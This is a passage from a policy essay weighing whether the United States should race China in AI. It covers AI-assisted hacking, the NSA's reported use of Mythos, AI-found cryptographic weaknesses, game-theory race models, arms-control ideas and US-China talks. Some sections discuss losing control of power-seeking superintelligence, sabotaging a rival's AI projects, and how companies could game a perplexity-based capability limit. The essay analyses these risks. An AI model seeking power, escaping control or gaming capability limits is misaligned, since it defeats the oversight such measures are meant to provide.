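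So an American lead has some defensive value, because it gives defenders a head start. But the lead would usually be less useful than it is in the example. Hackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the manufacturer fixed, and they may then need only days to write an attack. Chinese hackers can also use American models. In either case L is close to zero, and only installing the fixes faster helps.

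The intruders' intent and reach are therefore good reasons to strengthen infrastructure defenses quickly. They don't justify the whole military race, since better targeting software or drones wouldn't protect a water utility from cyberattacks.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The US government's experience with Mythos is the best evidence about where strong hacking AI is found. Axios' *Scoop* reported in April 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had given the model to only about 40 organizations, most of which were searching their own systems for flaws. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the NSA tried the model on Microsoft's software and liked its speed.

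The NSA was apparently using Claude Mythos for cyberattacks too. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Neither organization had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). In an article that ChinaTechNews reprinted, a recently departed senior official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

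The most dramatic claim about Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner, who told a Senate hearing on June 11 that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from Rudd. An unnamed US official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Mythos also had the agencies' cooperation, which a Chinese hacker would not have.

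Even in the modest version, some of the country's most carefully protected networks had flaws that a commercial American product could find in about an afternoon. The United States had these flaws even though it also had the better model, which is a good reason not to assume that a lead in AI makes a country's networks secure.

Mythos may also be less special than these stories suggest. In June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company complied by switching them off for all customers. More than 100 security specialists asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).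 Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work.

The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July found a clear American advantage at exploiting flaws in Chrome. The specialists could still be right about everyday security work, where many flaws are much easier to exploit than those in a modern browser.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

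Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets a computer verify another's identity. Almost everything on the internet depends on it, so the first country to break it would have a huge advantage in spying. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some cryptography in use today. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and Anthropic (2026), which published the statement, says they are not "an immediate threat to the public".

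Many people confused these weaknesses with another discovery. On November 30 Anthropic had described a theoretical attack on some of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers called that attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The weaknesses in the joint statement are in other algorithms, which nobody has publicly named, and do not affect the new standards. It isn't known whether the findings break those algorithms completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

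The discoveries suggest that the strongest known AI for this kind of work belongs to American companies. Earlier evidence came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data.

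China's silence is weak evidence that it has nothing similar, because a Chinese intelligence agency that found such a weakness would want to use it and would be unlikely to announce it. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third developer with slightly older models might well do the same. The companies make this point themselves when they write that "American labs are not the only research labs". The point is sound, although they use it to argue against slowing down legitimate research, and both would lose business if the government restricted their models.

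Supporters of a race can rightly say that it was lucky the Americans found the weaknesses first, and this is the best example so far of a lead in AI helping with defense. But the lead only gave defenders more time. Organizations still have to replace the old cryptography, as they would whoever had found the weaknesses. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to the new standards and told them to build systems in which they can easily swap one algorithm for another. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A small utility with 20-year-old controllers will probably need much longer.

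### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

Nobody has measured the overall effect of AI on the balance between attack and defense. To do so, researchers would need to follow many similar organizations, some with AI defenses and some without, and count the break-ins as attackers' AI improved. Most published evidence covers parts of the problem.

Defenders have done well at finding flaws. The organizations in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos with defenders, had found more than 10,000 by early June 2026, according to WinBuzzer. A software company can also repair a flaw before it sells the product. But people still have to write, test and install the repairs, which is a lot of work for 10,000 flaws.

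Attackers gain most from speed because they can act as soon as they have a working method, while a hospital can't restart every machine the same day to install an update. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership warned that the timeline for AI-assisted attacks was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They expected hospitals and water plants to be among the targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of these companies sell AI for defense, but the rise in attacks that autumn suggests they were right to expect trouble soon.

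Cryptography may turn out better for defenders. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is already replacing its old algorithms, so AI can test the new ones before everyone depends on them. Green added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on.

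For now, AI probably helps defend large software companies and well-staffed networks, and helps attackers against anyone slow to install updates, including many American utilities. Better models could widen the gap between these two groups unless someone also pays to have the updates installed.

### Basic security, defensive AI and offensive AI

The table compares what three possible responses would do about the problems in the intrusion reports. The entries are judgments based on the cases above, since nobody has tested the three responses side by side.

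| Problem | Basic security at utilities | AI for defense | Offensive AI as a deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws with an available fix | Solves most of it | Can find the affected devices, but someone must install the fix | Little effect |
| Intruders with stolen passwords | A second proof of identity blocks many of them | Can notice unusual behavior | Little effect |
| Flaws nobody has found yet | Isolated control systems limit the damage | Can find many before the product is on sale | Little effect |
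| Spying through telephone companies | Makes it harder | Can find intruders sooner | Unlikely to stop it, since both countries spy |
| Sabotage in a war over Taiwan | Shortens the disruption | Speeds up the response | Might dissuade Beijing, if the threat is credible |

Basic security would have made the most difference in the documented cases. It also works against criminals and Russian hackers, and it doesn't depend on how good Chinese models are. But thousands of separate organizations have to implement it, many with no security staff. Joyce suggested federal grants for them. Cable supported the PILLAR Act, a bill to give state and local governments more resources for security.

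AI could help most at the companies that make the software. Cable said they should use frontier models to find flaws in their own products, so that every customer would benefit without having to run a model. AI that watches a utility's network is harder to justify. Dunford, Townsend and Morell are right that it could catch intruders who look like employees, but a program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 2,000 daily logins would produce 20 false alarms a day, and in a town water department the person who checks them might also have to repair the pumps.

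Offensive AI is the only one of the three that fits the idea of matching China. Sutton argued for more offensive options in April, telling Congress that a "purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". She has a point about sabotage, because no utility can keep out every intruder, and Chinese leaders might hesitate to cut off American water if they expected to lose their own. Rudd, by contrast, stopped short of endorsing more aggressive responses at his confirmation hearing in January, according to Nextgov's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026).

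However, a deterrent only has to threaten more harm than the attack is worth, so it doesn't need to be better than the other side's weapon. The United States could also make that threat with sanctions or missiles. Cyber weapons are awkward deterrents because a country that reveals exactly what they can do gives its rival a chance to fix the flaws they exploit. Chinese leaders might also read American preparations to use them as a plan to attack first.

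Offense can also compete directly with defense. If the NSA uses Mythos to find a flaw in Microsoft's software, it can protect American utilities by telling Microsoft, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign networks that run the same software. The two compete for money too. Senator Ron Wyden complained in 2025 that new funds for offensive operations came as the administration was cutting defensive programs, according to PYMNTS's *Defense Department to Spend $1 Billion on ‘Offensive Cyber Operations’*. In April 2026, witnesses told a House committee that a shrinking workforce was limiting the Department of Homeland Security's ability to respond to sophisticated attacks (Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Warn Lagging IT And Communications Technology Threatens U.S. Security* (2026)). That department includes CISA, which helped Littleton rebuild its network.

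## Deciding whether matching China makes the United States safer

A government can be right to fear its rival and still make itself less safe by arming against it. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. When one country takes steps to protect itself, its rival can't be sure that protection is the only purpose, so it prepares for something worse. The first country then takes those preparations as proof that it was right to worry.

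If the United States buys thousands of autonomous drones to stop an invasion of Taiwan, Chinese planners might notice that the same drones could blockade Chinese ports, and order more missiles to destroy them. American planners would probably see the missiles as preparation for an invasion. According to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, hedging that one side considers reasonable can look like aggression to the other, and uncertainty about AI makes such misreadings more likely.

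The dilemma is much worse for some kinds of AI than for others. A town can patch its firewall without threatening anyone, but AI that tracks missile submarines threatens China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, even if the United States wants it only as a precaution.

The dilemma also explains less when a rival wants something it can get only by force. Taiwan is the obvious case, because American weakness there could invite an attack. Dodge and Hochberg argue more generally that a rival's political goals are a bigger problem than its weapons.

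### Two games with different answers

Whether racing makes sense depends partly on what a country would gain by racing alone. In the game below, each country either races or holds back. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and the American payoff comes first in each pair. The letter x is a country's payoff if it races while the other holds back.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
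| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, x |
| United States races | x, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let q be the chance that China holds back. The United States can then expect:

- 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q if it holds back
- xq + 2(1 − q) if it races

If x is 5, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q. That is 2 − q more than the 4q from holding back, and because q can't be more than 1, racing is always better by at least one point. The same calculation applies to China, so both countries race and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help, since the United States would do better by racing even if it were certain that China would hold back.

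If x is 3, racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Holding back is worth 4q, so it is better when q is more than 2/3. At an 80 percent chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 50 percent, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5. This is an assurance game, in which each country wants to hold back only if the other does. Inspections and honest talks can change the outcome because they can raise q above 2/3.

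Even a prisoner's dilemma can allow restraint if the countries play it year after year. Suppose x is 5 and each country races forever once the other has cheated. A cheater gains one point in the first year (5 instead of 4) and loses two points in every later year (2 instead of 4). If a government values each year's result at δ times the year before, holding back pays when:

4 / (1 − δ) > 5 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

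This simplifies to δ > 1/3, so a government only has to care about next year more than a third as much as about this one. Strictly matching China, by racing if it races and holding back if it holds back, could sustain such an arrangement. China would gain nothing by holding back if the United States always tried to stay ahead, so that policy could not sustain it.

The arrangement fails if either side is slow to notice cheating, or if one year of cheating is enough to win for good. People who expect the first country with AGI to dominate the world believe a year would be enough, which is why their view makes agreements so hard to reach.

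### Which game a government is in

Whether matching China makes the United States safer depends partly on how likely a race is to end in a disaster that hurts the winner too. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 points without a disaster and 0 with one, and mutual restraint is worth 4. If the chance of disaster is one in six, racing alone is worth 5 on average, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is one in two, racing alone is worth 3, and the game is an assurance game. The game changes at one in three, where racing alone is also worth 4.

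Economists have found a similar pattern in more elaborate models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance under the threat of a shared disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

A government should also ask how long a lead would last and how large it would be. If rivals catch up within months, as Chinese developers did in 2026, winning alone is worth less, and x is probably lower. If AI starts to improve itself so fast that rivals can't catch up, x could be very high for a country that keeps control of its AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, finds that a country that is behind usually waits to catch up before using a dangerous technology. A very hostile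 country close behind the leader is more likely to take the risk early.

Whether matching China makes the United States safer can depend on the kind of military AI. Software that plans fuel deliveries is unlikely to cause a shared disaster, so each army has good reason to adopt it whatever the other does. A shared disaster is easiest to imagine with superintelligence. A government that treats both as a single race will probably be too cautious about logistics software or too reckless about superintelligence.

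### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They wanted to know how far competing teams would cut safety in order to finish first. In their model:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability c that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
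- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions always slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But the team also adds the same amount of risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if µ/(en) is more than 1.

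Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

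Disaster becomes more likely with more enmity and more teams. Surprisingly, it also becomes more likely when teams know more about their capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead of the second team and enmity (e) is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

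Taken literally, this result makes it worrying that public tests show American and Chinese models to be close. It also gives some support to people who want a big American lead, since a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. But in the theoretical model behind this result, capability is a matter of luck and teams can't spend money to increase it, so we can't use the model to judge whether trying to build a big lead would be safe.

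*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reached a less one-sided result about knowledge. When countries learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart and take more risks if they find they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

The model also assumes that precautions slow developers down, which isn't always true, because an army may get more use out of a reliable system than a fast, careless one. It has the teams choose only once, with no chance to negotiate or punish cheating. Experiments can test some of these assumptions. One published in July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, points the same way as the model, as its title suggests, but an idealised game is very different from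 a decision in the White House.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues make the fullest case against a race to superintelligence. They think it would expose the United States to three dangers.

The most obvious objection to racing is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, and American talk of a race could push China into a contest it has not clearly entered. Dodge and Hochberg reply that going "as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way to stay ahead. They can also point to the large American advantage in chips, which makes defeat less likely. This is a good answer about the odds of losing, but it doesn't address the possibility that American racing would make China a more determined opponent.

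The next danger is war. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could go into a crisis expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. A country might also attack first if it saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage. This would be especially dangerous in Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips.

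Rendall and colleagues admit there are reasons to doubt this. Politicians may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A disarming nuclear attack would also be extremely hard to carry out, even with very good AI. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that the attacker would have to simultaneously keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy all its missile submarines within minutes and find its mobile launchers. If each task had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the attacker would have only about a 73 percent chance of managing all three. Few leaders would accept the remaining 27 percent chance of nuclear retaliation.

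But a leader who only fears such an attack might be quicker to launch in a crisis. Supporters of racing answer that an American lead would deter China from starting the crisis. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI might also reduce misunderstandings and help monitor arms control agreements. The deterrence argument fits an American lead in drones for defending Taiwan fairly well, but a lead in finding Chinese submarines could make a crisis more dangerous, because China might respond by preparing its nuclear forces to launch faster.

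The last danger is loss of control. Developers don't yet know how to make sure a very capable AI pursues the goals they intended, and a race would leave them less time to find out. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that leaders could still tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

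The usual reply, that the more careful country should build superintelligence first because someone will build it anyway, works only if that country could control what it built. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main difference between people who expect superintelligence to bring dominance and people who expect it to bring extinction. If nobody can control superintelligence, the United States gains nothing by building it first, so evidence about control matters more to this part of the decision than evidence about China.

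The objection about control is much weaker for ordinary military AI, because a targeting program that makes mistakes can kill the wrong people but won't take over the world.

### How race talk affects regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the idea of a race does harm even before anyone builds a dangerous AI, because politicians and companies use the idea to block safety rules. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban did not become law.

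Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks this reasoning depends on three mistaken beliefs: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules seriously slow companies down, and that a country without such rules is safer. The first criticism fits the short lags that testers measured in 2026. Abiri's own evidence for it is weaker. He writes that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, but percentages like these are a poor measure of how many months one country is behind the other.

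His evidence that rules don't slow innovation comes largely from environmental regulation. Studies of those rules have generally found small effects on competitiveness, but a limit on car exhaust is not much like a safety test for a frontier model. China is a more direct comparison, since its developers have stayed close to the leaders despite binding rules on AI.

Dodge and Hochberg worry that only American companies would obey the rules. That is a reason to distrust a treaty that China could break in secret, but a weaker reason to reject domestic rules that would make American models safer or harder to steal, because such rules can be worth having whatever China does.

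Talk of a race with China has not blocked all oversight either. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). But the accord is voluntary, and such commitments are easiest to abandon when a competitor is catching up.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

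The United States has raced against an imagined lead before. In 1955, American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). Many Americans concluded that they needed to build B-52s faster, but the "bomber gap" never appeared. A "missile gap" then frightened Americans more, because they thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles.

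In fact the United States was ahead. It had about 40 such missiles in service, ten times as many as the Soviet Union, according to an account quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). American satellite photographs helped settle the question in 1961.

The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted what American leaders would have wanted in their place. But the Soviet Union had little experience of long-range bombing, and its planners thought mainly about war on land. James Schlesinger, later a defense secretary, thought that memories of Pearl Harbor had pushed Americans to build quickly against gaps that were "imaginary", according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), which also published Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control. The Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but officials sidelined them.

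The American rush did more than cost money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that it brought long-range missiles into service sooner and that better intelligence could have delayed them. These missiles leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of an attack. The Soviet Union was building them too, so they would have entered service eventually. Still, the United States brought on this danger sooner by trying to catch up with a country it was already ahead of.

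The comparison with AI fits some claims better than others. Anyone can download and test several of the best Chinese frontier models. The PLA's secret systems and the companies' unreleased models are more like the Soviet missiles of 1958, because outsiders have to guess about them. Americans who think AGI will decide the rivalry may also assume too easily that Chinese leaders agree. But analysts can also underestimate China, as some did in 2026 when they failed to foresee how quickly Chinese developers would catch up.

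In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous. This history also complicates that lesson, because better information in 1961 showed that there was much less to race against.

In a statement to the Senate, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, described a "still-extensive" gap between what military AI could do and what armed forces wanted from it. Shanahan (2025) also writes that the US and Chinese militaries are racing to combine AI with autonomous machines, even though the technology is imperfect, because the possible advantages are too great to ignore. Planners in the 1950s likewise acted on what a weapon might soon do.

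But critics of a race can't cite him as a supporter, because in the same Senate statement he wrote that a state that adopts AI quickly and widely could gain "perhaps even decisive" advantages. His comparison supports testing systems before relying on them, but it doesn't show that it would be safe for the United States to adopt them slowly.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay made the case for racing to superintelligence, wanted the United States to have a "healthy lead" so that its developers could slow down at the most dangerous moment and do extra safety work. He thought that once it was clear the United States would win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

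The American lead over China may be too short to allow much extra safety work. With a lead of about three months, as in early December 2026, American developers could gain only three more months for safety work, even if they gave up the whole lead. They would also have to pause together, because a company that paused alone would soon be overtaken by another American company, long before China caught up.

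Rendall and colleagues have other doubts. China might attack before the United States finished, or refuse the deal. American leaders might not use their lead to work on safety once they had it, and a government that alone controlled superintelligence could use it against its own citizens.

The US government could put independent evaluators inside companies to check whether they were slowing down, as Anthropic and METR have shown is possible. Convincing China would be much harder. Chinese officials would have to believe that the United States had stopped using its growing lead, and they would probably want access to American data centers first.

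### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed another approach, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expected rivals to sabotage a country that was close to gaining sole control of superintelligence, and they thought this threat could discourage every country from trying. Spies or hackers would act first, and missiles aimed at data centers would be a last resort.

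The threat works only if each country can see a dangerous project in time and stop it. Large data centers are visible from space, but a better training method is not, and it could turn an ordinary data center into a dangerous one overnight. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, though they note the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

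Both countries would also need hidden access to each other's networks, the kind of access American officials condemn Volt Typhoon for seeking. An intruder who can cut power to a data center may also be able to cut power to a hospital. The victim would have trouble telling whether an attack was a limited warning or the start of a war.

Spies would do the checking under this option instead of inspectors, so countries that don't trust each other could use it. But it gives each country a reason to hide its best work.

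### Promises about nuclear decisions

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Britain and France have made similar commitments, according to Horowitz (2026).

The danger they address is real. Horowitz explains that people who trust a machine too much stop looking for its errors. A missed error matters little when a calculator is splitting a restaurant bill, but it could do great harm when a program trained on too little data wrongly reports a missile launch.

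Nobody can verify the promise directly, since neither country will let foreigners inspect its nuclear command software. A government could also keep the promise while AI decides which warnings a leader sees. With only minutes to respond, the leader might approve whatever the AI recommended.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons can still be useful because cheating brings little benefit. Leaders rarely want to hand these weapons to a machine, so the situation looks more like the assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma. The exception is a country that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could partly automate retaliation, and Rendall and colleagues think a weaker power might want something similar. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it would find the promise harder to keep if American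 AI threatened its submarines.

### Limits on what AI may do

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

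Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Testers calculate it from the probability p that the model gives to each of N tokens in a text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50 percent has a perplexity of 2. At 90 percent, the perplexity is about 1.11. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a floor that companies must not go below without approval.

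Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to work with OpenAI. He also warned that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stop improving its model's predictions and instead train it harder on practical tasks, such as by rewarding it for writing code that works. The model might become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same.

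Verification would be fairly easy for a model that outsiders can run, as long as the testers keep the text secret, but much harder for a model that a company had trained and not disclosed. An agreement among American companies would also not limit Chinese companies unless they joined.

Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible". They are right that an inspector can't judge a model's purpose by looking at a server. But they also want the United States to control the supply of chips, factory equipment and electricity because these are concentrated in a few places. Inspectors could track the same inputs to find the largest training projects, though satellite images of a data center don't show what its chips are doing. Tracking inputs would become less useful as developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips, which Rendall and colleagues expect in the long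 run.

### Sharing ways to make AI safe

Some steps need no verification. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It did this because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI too, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of it.

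Sharing safety research is difficult because some of it also makes AI more capable. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably would improve a drone as well as a chatbot. The United States would have to choose what to share case by case, and would gain most from sharing methods that prevent accidents without making weapons better.

*The IAEA Solution* describes a larger bargain of this kind, in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. In theory such a pact can enforce itself, because each side would lose something by breaking it. But when the reward for being first is high, whether the pact can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

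In 2026 the obvious U.S. offer to China would be chips. The Carnegie Endowment opposes trading them for Chinese safety commitments, as well as any grand bargain to end the competition. Its objection to the trade is strong because China could use the chips for years, while the United States might never find out whether China had kept its promises.

### The US-China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted American export controls lifted. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years.

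The talks resumed after President Trump visited China in May 2026. Both governments agreed to set up an official dialogue, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's most important achievements (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In September, Xi came to Washington. According to China's account of that meeting, the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). The two governments were due to hold the dialogue by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks (Slashdot 2026, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*).

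Trump and Xi both rejected calls from American technology workers and executives to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" in November, but the governments have published no limit on any AI system. Their talks are therefore about managing a competition that both intend to continue.

American specialists disagree about what the United States should seek in AI talks with China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical advice on cyber threats, the misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable AI. They would keep export controls out of the talks and send technical experts with senior officials, so that the two sides don't talk past each other as they did in Geneva. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*,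 expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and would combine narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls.

Both proposals would keep the talks narrow, and neither would give up American chips. They differ mainly over pressure on China. McGuire's approach makes sense if China will accept limits only when it can't catch up. It could backfire if the pressure convinced Chinese leaders that the United States wanted to hold their country back permanently, which many of them already suspect.

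The emergency communication channel that the two governments have agreed to set up is the easiest part to check. It could keep either government from mistaking a runaway hacking agent for a deliberate attack, and it does not require either one to reveal how good its AI is. Officials can test it in quiet times by calling and seeing who answers, but a crisis is a harder test. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.
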